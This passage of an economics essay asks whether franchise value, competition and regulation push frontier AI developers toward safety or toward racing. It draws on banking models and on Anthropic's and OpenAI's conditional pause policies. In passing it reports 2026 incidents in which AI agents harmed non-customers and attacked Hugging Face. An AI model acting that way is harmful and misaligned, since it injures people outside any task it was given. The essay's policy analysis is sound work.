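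But a company can also fail by running out of money. Suppose a safety programme would lower a startup's chance of a ruinous accident by 0.5 percentage points but raise its chance of running out of cash by 1 point. The startup is more likely to survive without the programme, and the more valuable its franchise, the more reason it has to skip the programme. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, companies that mainly fear running out of money take less care than in Shavell's, while those that mainly fear liability may take more care than is efficient. Trout thinks many AI startups mainly fear falling behind their competitors.

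### Customers can pay for safety

So far H has covered only outsiders. Customers are in a better position, because they can refuse to buy a product they expect to harm them, or insist on a lower price. For example, a developer whose models often invent facts will lose business to one whose models don't, so it has a reason to fix the problem even if no court ever makes it pay damages.

Customers often can't tell how safe a product is before they buy it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained how a high price can solve this problem. If a company charges well above its costs, it has future profits to lose if customers find out that it has cheated them.

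Suppose a developer can serve a customer properly for $6 a year, or for $5 if it skips some tests that the customer can't see. Each year the customer has a 10 percent chance of finding out and leaving for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of $1 every year from next year on is worth $9 today.

| | Price of $6.50 | Price of $7.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit if it runs the tests | $0.50 | $1.50 |
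| Gain from skipping them for a year | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Value of future profits from the customer | $4.50 | $13.50 |
| Expected loss from skipping the tests | $0.45 | $1.35 |
| Choice | Skip them | Run them |

The developer runs the tests only if it charges at least $7.11. If customers always found out within a year, $6.11 would be enough. This is the same as the no-gambling condition for a bank, except that the customer leaves the developer instead of the regulator closing the bank.

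In Klein and Leffler's theory, competitors can't eliminate the bond by undercutting this price, because customers who understand the problem will not trust anyone who charges less. Competitors instead spend their extra profits on advertising and other investments that would become worthless if customers left. These investments use up the profits, but each company still has a business to lose.

An important difference from banking is that an AI developer's customers might be willing to pay for safety, though only if they understand the risk and would eventually notice that something was wrong. Insured depositors have no reason to insist that their bank earn a healthy margin, so competition can destroy its franchise value without any of them objecting. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research suggesting that reputation works less well when there are more companies or their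 products are more alike. If AI models become interchangeable, customers may put less pressure on developers to make them safe.

### Competition to sell safer products

Competition can also push companies towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one developer sells access to an AI model to several firms, which then compete for customers. They might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. The chatbot saves them money, but sometimes it gives bad legal advice and damages their reputation. Events happen in this order:

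1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits all the firms.
2. Each firm negotiates the fee it will pay the developer.
3. Each firm can add safety training of its own, which benefits only itself.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, n is the effective amount of safety-training data, b measures how costly the chatbot's accidents are, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces them. If b is 0.4 and β is 0.5, accidents add 0.04 to the cost of each sale with 100 training examples and 0.02 with 400.

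Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. For example, take two firms with fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) in a market of 1,000 typical customers. Extra safety training would reduce a firm's cost per sale from 0.40 to 0.35. Leaving out the price of the training and the developer's fee, Tsoy's equations give these profits:

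| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adds training | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Only the first adds it | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Both add it | 53.9 | 53.9 |

If the training costs 10, each firm gains by adding it whatever the other does. Both add it, and each ends up with 43.9, less than if neither had. Both would rather agree to spend less, but competition stops them, and their customers get a safer product.

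The developer may spend too little on safety training even though nobody outside the market gets hurt, because the firms that pay its fees keep part of the benefit. If the training were worth 10 to those firms but the developer could raise its fees by only 5, it would spend no more than 5.

This isn't evidence that competition between frontier developers makes them safer. Tsoy's main analysis has only one developer, so the only competition is between the firms using its model. It covers everyday errors that hurt those firms through lost reputation or penalties, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. When most of the harm falls on people who never deal with those firms, the firms have much less reason to pay for preventing it.

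### Outsiders have nothing to withdraw

Researchers can estimate the cost of a company's lost reputation by subtracting fines, damages and clean-up costs from the fall in its market value. If misconduct causes a fall of $100 million and those costs explain $90 million, lost reputation accounts for at most $10 million. The method relies on investors judging the long-term effects correctly soon after the news, but it lets researchers compare cases with different kinds of victim.

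*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined the share prices of US companies that had broken environmental laws. Their shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, and there was little sign that customers or business partners had also punished them. Pollution mostly hurts people who live nearby, and a steelmaker's customers have no reason to expect worse steel because the company polluted a river.

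The results are very different when a company cheats the people it deals with. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that US regulators had penalised for misstating their accounts. They estimated that the companies lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. Investors who can't trust a company's accounts will pay less for its shares, and its suppliers and lenders may want better terms.

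*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that when British regulators announced penalties against financial firms, the firms suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines if the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but none if it had harmed third parties. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between pollution and fraud, because the cases came from the same country and enforcement system.

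None of these studies covers a disaster on the scale that people fear from AI, but they fit what happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents mostly harmed people who were not its customers and its revenue kept growing. They also suggest that a more valuable franchise may do nothing to protect outsiders. If a developer loses no reputation by harming them, fV is just the legal penalty. A $1.5 billion penalty is 0.15 percent of a franchise worth $1,000 billion and 0.075 percent of one worth $2,000 billion, so when V doubles, f halves and the developer has the same amount to lose.

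With G at $20 billion, a penalty of $1.5 billion would not deter the developer even if rushing were certain to cause the harm. A penalty grows with V only if it takes away part of the business itself. Banks have always faced this kind of penalty. For an AI developer, it could mean closure, a ban from a large market, or a ban on training new models.

### How well the two groups can be separated

The division between customers and outsiders is less clear for AI than for a steelmaker. About one in nine people in the world use ChatGPT every week, so a disaster that hit people at random would harm many customers. Even a customer who escaped harm might worry that a model capable of attacking a stranger's computers could attack theirs next. Customers would then learn something about the product from the harm, as investors learn something about a company from its false accounts.

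Rival developers could also be among the victims. Trout expects an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. If such an accident cost each of four developers $100 billion, the industry would lose $400 billion, but the developer that caused it would have a financial reason to prevent only its own $100 billion loss.

Customers may also want things that put outsiders at risk. A model that refuses fewer requests about hacking is more useful both to a company testing its own defences and to a criminal. If the company can easily switch to a less restrictive model, competition for its business gives developers a reason to weaken their safeguards. The company benefits, but any additional victims of hacking are probably people who never bought anything from the developer.

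Trout expects competition to reduce many of the frequent errors that annoy customers, but not the risk of rare catastrophes, because preventing those doesn't reliably bring in more business. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety problems, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer said "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. However, the survey measured opinions about research priorities, not how much developers spend on protecting outsiders.

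## Does a valuable franchise slow an AI developer down or make it hurry?

In the basic banking model, a bank that turns down a gamble keeps its franchise. In Repullo's model, rivals that gamble may take some of the bank's deposits by paying higher rates, but the bank can win them back the following year by raising its own rate. An AI developer that delays a model could lose part of its business for good. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes how a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors it needs to pay for its next model. A more valuable business also has more to lose from delay.

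### Adding displacement to the condition

The condition G < p·f·V assumes that a developer still has its whole franchise after waiting. Now let q be the displacement loss, the expected share of franchise value that the developer loses to rivals by waiting. V is what the franchise is worth if the developer keeps up with its rivals and has no accident. On average, rushing leaves it with G + (1 − p·f)V, and waiting leaves it with (1 − q)V. It therefore rushes when

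G + qV > p·f·V

The following example uses invented figures and is not a result from the economics literature. Suppose G is $20 billion and p·f is 5 percent, for example because rushing adds 10 percentage points to the probability of an accident that would destroy half the developer's franchise value.

| Displacement loss, q | Franchise value above which it waits | Net gain from rushing if V is $1,000 billion | Net gain from rushing if V is $2,000 billion |
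|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 billion | −$30 billion | −$80 billion |
| 3% | $1,000 billion | 0 | −$20 billion |
| 5% | None | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 6% | None | $30 billion | $40 billion |

If waiting loses the developer no business, it waits whenever its franchise is worth more than $400 billion. At a q of 3 percent, it waits only if the franchise is worth more than $1,000 billion. At 6 percent, it rushes however much the franchise is worth, and doubling V from $1,000 billion to $2,000 billion raises the net gain from rushing from $30 billion to $40 billion. A larger V favours restraint only if p·f is greater than q.

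A p·f of 5 percent is probably too high. In the earlier example that combined a limited incident with a much rarer disaster, p·f is only 0.125 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of permanently losing a fifth of the business to a rival would outweigh that, so a more valuable franchise would be a reason to rush.

### Why it matters what rivals do

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on whether its rivals wait too. Suppose two similar developers each have a franchise worth $1,000 billion, with G and p·f as before. A developer that waits loses 6 percent of its franchise if the other rushes, but only 1 percent if the other also waits.

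| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from rushing, G + qV | $30 billion | $80 billion |
| Expected loss from an accident, p·f·V | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Choice | Wait | Rush |

Each developer does what it expects the other to do, like the banks in Repullo's model when both equilibria exist. If each trusted the other to wait, both would wait. But a developer that rushed alone might take so many of its rival's customers that waiting would cost it 4 percent even if the rival also waited. The gain from rushing would then be $60 billion, and each developer would rush whatever it expected the other to do. A promise to wait would hold only if somebody could enforce it.

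A reckless rival can also reduce what a careful developer loses by waiting. If a disaster closed the rival, the careful developer might gain its customers, as the surviving banks do in Perotti and Suarez's model. This would lower q, provided that the disaster didn't also ruin the careful developer or turn customers against AI in general.

### What older research says about leaders and challengers

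Economists have long disagreed about whether a company with a profitable product has more or less reason to innovate than a newcomer. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a company in a competitive industry would, because the invention would replace a product that already earns the monopolist a profit. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* that a monopolist may have more to lose if a rival gets the invention.

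A simple example shows how both can be right. These are yearly profits in a market with one incumbent and one possible newcomer:

| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody introduces the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent introduces it | 130 | 0 |
| The newcomer introduces it | 45 | 50 |

If the newcomer poses no threat, as in Arrow's situation, the incumbent gains only 30 from the new product, while a newcomer would gain 50. But if the newcomer will introduce the product unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent makes 130 by moving first and 45 by waiting, so moving first is worth 85. That is more than the newcomer's 50 because competition reduces the two companies' combined profit from 130 to 95.

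An AI developer with a long lead is closer to Arrow's incumbent. Its existing models keep selling while it tests the next one, so q is small. If a rival is about to release a comparable model, the developer is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent, and its profits are a reason to hurry. Their incumbent can secure its position with a patent it may never use, but an AI developer can't stop its rivals by training a model and keeping it unreleased. It may have to release the model to keep its customers, and it stays ahead only until the next release.

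A company that is behind has other reasons to take risks. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?*, studied two competitors who can choose how variable their progress is, but not how fast it is on average. A competitor that is far enough ahead plays safe, and one that is far enough behind takes risks, because steady progress would not let it catch up. Under some conditions, both take risks when neither is far ahead. The leading AI developers seem closer to that situation than to a race with one clear leader.

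The same pattern appears in the earlier example of developers competing for one large market, where the developer furthest behind would accept the most risk. But in Anderson and Cabral's model, "risk" means uncertain progress, not danger to other people. A struggling developer might bet on an unusual training method that is no more dangerous than the standard one. Their result suggests that such a developer would be less safe only if its riskier strategy also involved less testing or weaker safeguards.

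*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a formal model of an AI race in which a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without losing that lead.

A fallback can encourage risk-taking too. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, prove that people always become less risk-averse when they gain the option of giving up a bad result for something else. They give limited liability as an example, because a company whose project fails can declare bankruptcy. The leaders of an AI developer may also have fallbacks, such as selling the company or starting another one, which would make them more willing to take risks.

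### A large franchise and a secure one

A franchise is large if V is high and secure if q is low. Suppose that G is $20 billion and p·f is 5 percent for both of these developers:

| | Large but insecure | Smaller but secure |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise value | $2,000 billion | $500 billion |
| Displacement loss from waiting | 6% | 0% |
| Gain from rushing, G + qV | $140 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss from an accident | $100 billion | $25 billion |
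| Choice | Rush | Wait |

The developer with the smaller franchise is the careful one. In practice, a larger developer probably also earns more from an early release. If G is always 2 percent of V, size makes no difference, and a developer rushes whenever 2 percent plus q is greater than p·f. Similarly, the volume of a bank's deposits cancels out of the no-gambling condition.

Anthropic's position in September 2026 shows how hard it is to judge whether a developer's franchise is secure. Its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. But OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. That model soon accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. On OpenRouter, a service that gives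 software developers access to many models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

Some investors told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that Astra was no great threat because large companies are slow to replace suppliers. Investors also expected the lead to keep changing as developers released new models. Both views can be right if customers stay with a developer that falls slightly behind for a few months, in which case q is low even though no lead lasts. If customers move whenever a better model appears, q could be high for every developer.

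Protection from competition made a bank's franchise both larger and more secure, so banking economists had less need to separate size from security. An AI developer's share price can rise because investors expect a bigger market, but that doesn't stop a rival from taking the market.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

If displacement matters, we would expect a developer to promise restraint only when it has little to lose by waiting. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks fits this quite closely. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with commitments that depend on its competitors:

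| Situation | Displacement loss we would expect | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model | Low | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every close competitor can make such a case | Lower, because careful rivals may also wait | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
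| A close competitor lacks strong safeguards | High | No commitment to delay |

These promises apply only to what the policy calls "highly capable" models. In the February version, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The requirement for clear or strong evidence also limits the promises, because Anthropic often won't know what its competitors are about to release.

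Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* emphasise that the company can pause even when it hasn't promised to. In April, Anthropic said that this had always been true and it was only making it clearer. By July, the policy said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A developer that is free to pause but hasn't promised to can decide after seeing how much a pause would cost, so its rivals and customers can't rely on it to pause.

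Anthropic may have made the change for reasons other than displacement. It argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do useful safety research. A company that cared nothing for profit could make the same argument. A strict promise can also make a developer less honest about its risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

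The second row of the table helps to separate these explanations. If every close competitor were more careful than Anthropic, a company that cared only about its franchise would still want to keep up with them. Anthropic instead promises to stop and improve its safeguards, even if it loses business. This favours the safety explanation, but so far it is only a promise, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough.

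*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the policy change, acknowledges a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The writer points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic replied in the comments that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change. Both points can be true. Anthropic was never legally bound to pause, but breaking a clear promise would have damaged its reputation, and the new wording removes much of that risk.

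### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

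Anthropic's promise lapses when the company loses its lead, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Such a release raises q, because OpenAI's customers can buy the competitor's model. It may also lower p, the probability of harm that OpenAI's own release would add, because another model makes less difference to a criminal who can already get the same help elsewhere.

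This second effect gives OpenAI a reason other than lost business to relax its rules, though each developer could use the same reason to excuse a further relaxation. If five developers each raise the probability of a disaster by a small amount, such as 1 percentage point, together they raise it by 5 points.

### Calls to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development and that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could soon do far more damage. He wanted developers to take enough time over safety, but did not ask them to stop training models.

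Amodei proposed three steps, but committed Anthropic to only one of them without waiting for others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. The other two steps were joint limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. He thought a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

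We would expect this from a developer worried about displacement. Slowing down might lose it customers to a competitor, so Amodei wanted others to slow down too. Outside evaluators may be inconvenient, but they don't carry that risk. They could also make a joint slowdown easier, since a developer has less reason to fear being overtaken if someone it trusts can see that its rivals are keeping to the agreement.

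Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that a slower pace was needed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. The next day he added that companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei had asked for such an exemption because an agreement between competitors to slow down might be illegal. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wanted companies to set safety standards together while governments worked on new laws.

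Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

A slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order suits the leaders best, so we might expect companies that are behind to oppose it. Zuckerberg's reply fits this, but Musk's doesn't. Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Musk's three-word reply didn't commit him to anything, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

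About a week after Amodei's essay, The Standard reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter GPT-6 Astra. One source said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, but the report suggests that competition still influenced when Anthropic released them.

### Slowing down alone

In November, Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that it had begun to act on some of the principles he wanted governments to put into law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would:

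- wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable;
- postpone the main stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest;
- move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved;
- hold back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

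Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He thought six weeks was a long time when the leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, Anthropic had no long lead, and its policy may not have required it to wait. This counts against the idea that it holds back only when waiting would do little harm to its competitive position.

However, Anthropic may have expected to lose little from the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that it had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic also intended to use part of the delay to protect its models from theft. A competitor with a stolen copy could take Anthropic's customers without paying to train a model, so better security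 protects the franchise as well as the public.

Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. If investors had expected a six-week delay to reduce the company's value by several percent, the price might have fallen. But it had been moving sharply for weeks, and investors may have been reacting to something else, including the chance that new laws would slow Anthropic's competitors.

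Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. That is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted on its own, which suggests how much competition matters. Anthropic may have chosen a shorter wait because it was only an experiment. But each developer also loses less business when its competitors have to wait too, so it makes sense to accept a longer wait.

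### What statements show about motives

Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. A statement shows what a company is willing to say in public and gives others something to hold it to, but it doesn't reveal why the company said it, because companies with different motives can say the same thing.

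Publicity is one possible reason for a developer to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public when Amodei called for slowing it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a company spending billions racing to build the most capable models may not appeal to investors. If so, promising to slow down could help a developer raise money. Altman said that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. That is harder to explain as an attempt to sell shares, although OpenAI could still raise money privately.

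Legal requirements can also produce caution. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it wrote the document to show how its safety practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. It also kept its older framework, which includes precautions that the law doesn't require. These extra precautions are better evidence of OpenAI's own motives than the required ones, unless it adopted them because it expected stricter laws.

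Employees can put pressure on a company too. Employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's September essay links to. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. If he is right, competition for staff can make developers safer, because a careless one would lose people it needs. The letter is evidence that some employees want a slower pace, but its signers don't have to decide whether to lose customers by delaying a model.

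The leaders may also mean what they say. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of Amodei's essay that range from marketing before a share sale to complaints that it doesn't go nearly far enough, and chooses to take Amodei at his word. But sincere concern doesn't always lead to restraint. Amodei believes Anthropic can more easily persuade other developers to be careful when it leads the industry, though he admits that leading also speeds up the race. A developer that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it cares nothing for profit, because falling behind would reduce its influence.

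We can learn more from what a developer does when waiting threatens its business. Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's safety and security by January. If a competitor releases a much better model before then and Anthropic still waits, fear of losing its franchise to rivals can't be its main motive.

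## Can rules make an AI developer stake more of its own value?

A regulator can give a bank's owners more to lose by making them put more of their own money into the bank, or by protecting the bank's profits, which makes the franchise more valuable. Hellmann and colleagues found that these methods can conflict, because a bank that has to hold expensive capital earns less every year.

### When more capital makes a bank less careful

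In the example for the no-gambling condition, the bank had no capital. Suppose the regulator makes the owners put in 0.10 for every 1 of deposits. Investors expect a return of 1.12 on this money, but the prudent asset returns only 1.08, so the requirement costs the owners 0.004 a year per unit of deposits.

The capital discourages gambling because the owners lose it if the gamble fails. Their 0.10 grows to 0.108 in the prudent asset but to an average of only 0.1008 in the gamble, which leaves them with nothing one time in ten. The capital therefore reduces the gain from a year's gambling by 0.0072. But the yearly cost of holding it also reduces all the bank's future profits, so the owners have a less valuable franchise to protect.

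If k is the capital per unit of deposits and ρ is its gross cost, the highest deposit rate at which the bank is still prudent becomes

r̂(k) = (1 − δ)(α − θγ)(1 + k)/(1 − θ) + δ[α(1 + k) − ρk]

| Effect of requiring k = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the gain from a year's gambling | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| Fall in franchise value | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Fall in the expected loss of franchise value from gambling | 0.0036 | 0.0396 |
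| Threshold deposit rate without capital | 1.044 | 1.076 |
| Threshold deposit rate with capital | 1.048 | 1.073 |

The capital makes the bank harder to tempt into risk-taking when δ is 0.9, but easier to tempt when δ is 0.99. Patient owners value distant profits almost as much as this year's, so a small yearly cost greatly reduces the value of their franchise. When δ is about 0.95, the capital has no net effect on temptation.

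Even with the capital requirement, the patient bank is still the safer of the two. It stays prudent while paying depositors 7.3 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the impatient bank. The result also depends on capital costing more than the bank can earn on it. Hellmann and colleagues argue that the requirement itself makes capital expensive, because every bank has to raise more of it from a limited supply of willing investors.

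### Why limiting entry is not enough

A large enough capital requirement can still stop banks from gambling, but it has to be larger when banks can bid for each other's depositors, because a bank that plans to gamble gains from attracting more deposits first. A ceiling on deposit rates limits the bidding directly. It also protects banks' profits, so the regulator can require less capital.

The ceiling can deter gambling without reducing what careful banks pay. In the earlier example of banks on a circular road, with a margin of 0.04, a bank that wanted to gamble raised its rate from 1.04 to 1.06. It would gain 0.041 on average that year, more than its expected loss of 0.036. Under a ceiling of 1.042, it could attract only 5 percent more deposits and would gain only 0.034, so it would stay prudent. The other banks could still pay 1.04.

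Limits on entry also raise franchise value, but the remaining banks can still bid for each other's customers. In the same example, entry limits alone keep banks prudent only if depositors earn no more than about 3.6 percent, while a ceiling on deposit rates can keep them prudent with depositors earning 4.4 percent.

New banks can also reduce franchise value if opening one is cheap. If a franchise is worth 0.5 per unit of deposits and a new bank costs 0.2 to open, newcomers will enter until the franchise is worth about 0.2, too little in this example to prevent gambling. Hellmann and colleagues suggest a licence fee to make up the difference, here 0.3.

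Ceilings on deposit rates caused problems in the United States. After the oil shock of 1973, inflation rose above the fixed ceiling, so depositors lost purchasing power and had reason to move their money elsewhere. Banks also competed by giving away toasters, opening branches and advertising, which used up part of the profit the ceiling protected. Hellmann and colleagues would instead set the ceiling a fixed amount above the yield on government debt, so that it moved with inflation.

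### Fewer developers or a slower race

If a government licensed only two frontier developers, each would probably have a more valuable franchise, but they could still race to release the next model first. When the displacement loss q is greater than p·f, having a more valuable franchise would make them hurry more.

A rule on the pace of releases would be closer to a deposit-rate ceiling. If every close competitor had to test a new model for the same minimum time, a developer would lose few customers by waiting. Such a rule might not burden careful developers. A two-month minimum wouldn't delay a developer that already tests for three months, but it would stop a rival from releasing a model after two weeks.

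A testing period is harder to check than a deposit rate, however, because two months of tests can be thorough or nearly useless. Developers might also compete in other ways, such as making their models refuse fewer dangerous requests, just as banks competed by giving away toasters. Customers could switch to developers the rule doesn't cover, as savers switched to money market funds. If the rule delayed a good model, people would also have to wait for its benefits.

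Developers who agreed among themselves on a pace of development might need the exemption from competition law that Amodei asked for. They might also slow down more than safety required, because they could keep selling old models while spending less on new ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists competition law among the obstacles to cooperation on safety, along with distrust and differing views of the risks.

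Lawfare describes a possible solution, a body modeled on FINRA, through which US securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Each AI developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The body could require members to let experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. Lawfare concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that developers already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

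Hellmann and colleagues also mention limits on how fast a bank can grow, because a gambling bank profits by growing quickly. A comparable rule for AI could cap how many customers may use a new model in its first weeks. That would reduce G and might limit the damage from a hidden flaw. But it would also hold back a developer whose model was simply better, just as a growth limit would hold back a better bank.

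### What has to happen before a developer pays

A slower race reduces q but does not raise the forfeiture share f. Rules could raise f or make the developer pay for more of the external harm H. How large a penalty must be depends on what triggers it.

Suppose a developer would gain $20 billion by rushing. Rushing would add 1 percentage point to the probability of a disaster and 10 points to the probability of a near miss, a smaller incident that could easily have become a disaster. Inspectors would have a 50% chance of discovering that the developer had skipped required tests.

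| What triggers the penalty | Added probability if the developer rushes | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster | 1% | $2,000 billion |
| A near miss | 10% | $200 billion |
| A failed inspection | 50% | $40 billion |

If the developer is worth $1 trillion, even certain closure after a disaster won't deter it, but a much smaller penalty for failing an inspection will. However, people can usually agree that a disaster has happened, whereas inspectors have to judge whether a developer was careless, and they may get it wrong.

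### Capital and surety bonds

Hospitality Net's *Competition vs Cooperation*, co-written by the economist Margarita Samartín, describes a surety bond for banks. Investors put part of a bank's capital into a safe asset, such as government debt. They earn a return on the asset while the bank does well and lose the asset if the bank goes bankrupt. In the economists' theoretical model, the bond restores franchise value without reducing competition.

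An AI developer could lose the bond after a specified kind of harm or a failed inspection. A court or an independent panel would decide whether either had happened. Bankruptcy would be the wrong trigger because a developer can cause serious harm and stay solvent. If a third party held the money, a government could take it without interrupting the developer's service, so the threat of losing the bond is more believable than the threat of being shut down.

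But a bond that the developer loses only after a disaster would have to be very large. A $20 billion bond adds only $0.2 billion to the expected cost of taking a 1 percent risk of disaster. If the developer would also lose the bond after a failed inspection, it would add about $10 billion, given the probabilities in the table.

A bond could also backfire, as bank capital can. Suppose a $20 billion bond costs the owners 4 percent a year more than it earns, or $0.8 billion. With δ at 0.99, this reduces the value of their franchise by $80 billion. If a disaster would certainly close the company, the owners would have $60 billion less to lose with the bond than without it. If f is only 0.1, their possible loss of franchise value falls by $8 billion, so the bond leaves them with $12 billion more to lose. A bond is therefore less likely to backfire with an AI developer than with a bank, because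 the developer expects to keep most of its franchise after causing harm.

### Insurance and the nuclear industry

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. It makes the company safer only if the insurer does enough to prevent accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when this happens. Its author, Trout, works for a company that insures AI, although he says the company did not fund the research.

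Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work unless the developer is liable for the harm. If a developer owes its victims nothing, a liability insurer has no claims to prevent.

Trout thinks insurance would do the most good if:

- only the few frontier developers had to buy it, and only for specified catastrophes;
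- each policy covered about $2 billion or more;
- insurers could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure;
- developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries;
- the insurer was financially strong enough to pay;
- developers were liable even if nobody could prove carelessness.

He expects much less from a rule that makes many companies buy $100 million of insurance against all kinds of accidents, because insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims to show how risky each customer was.

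Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover losses from AI catastrophes above about $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another. If developers failed to form one, the government could make insurance companies offer joint cover.

His main precedent is nuclear power. US utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, clarified who would be liable and promised government help with the largest losses. The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and charges more for riskier ones. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government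 report had estimated once in 20,000. A later study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

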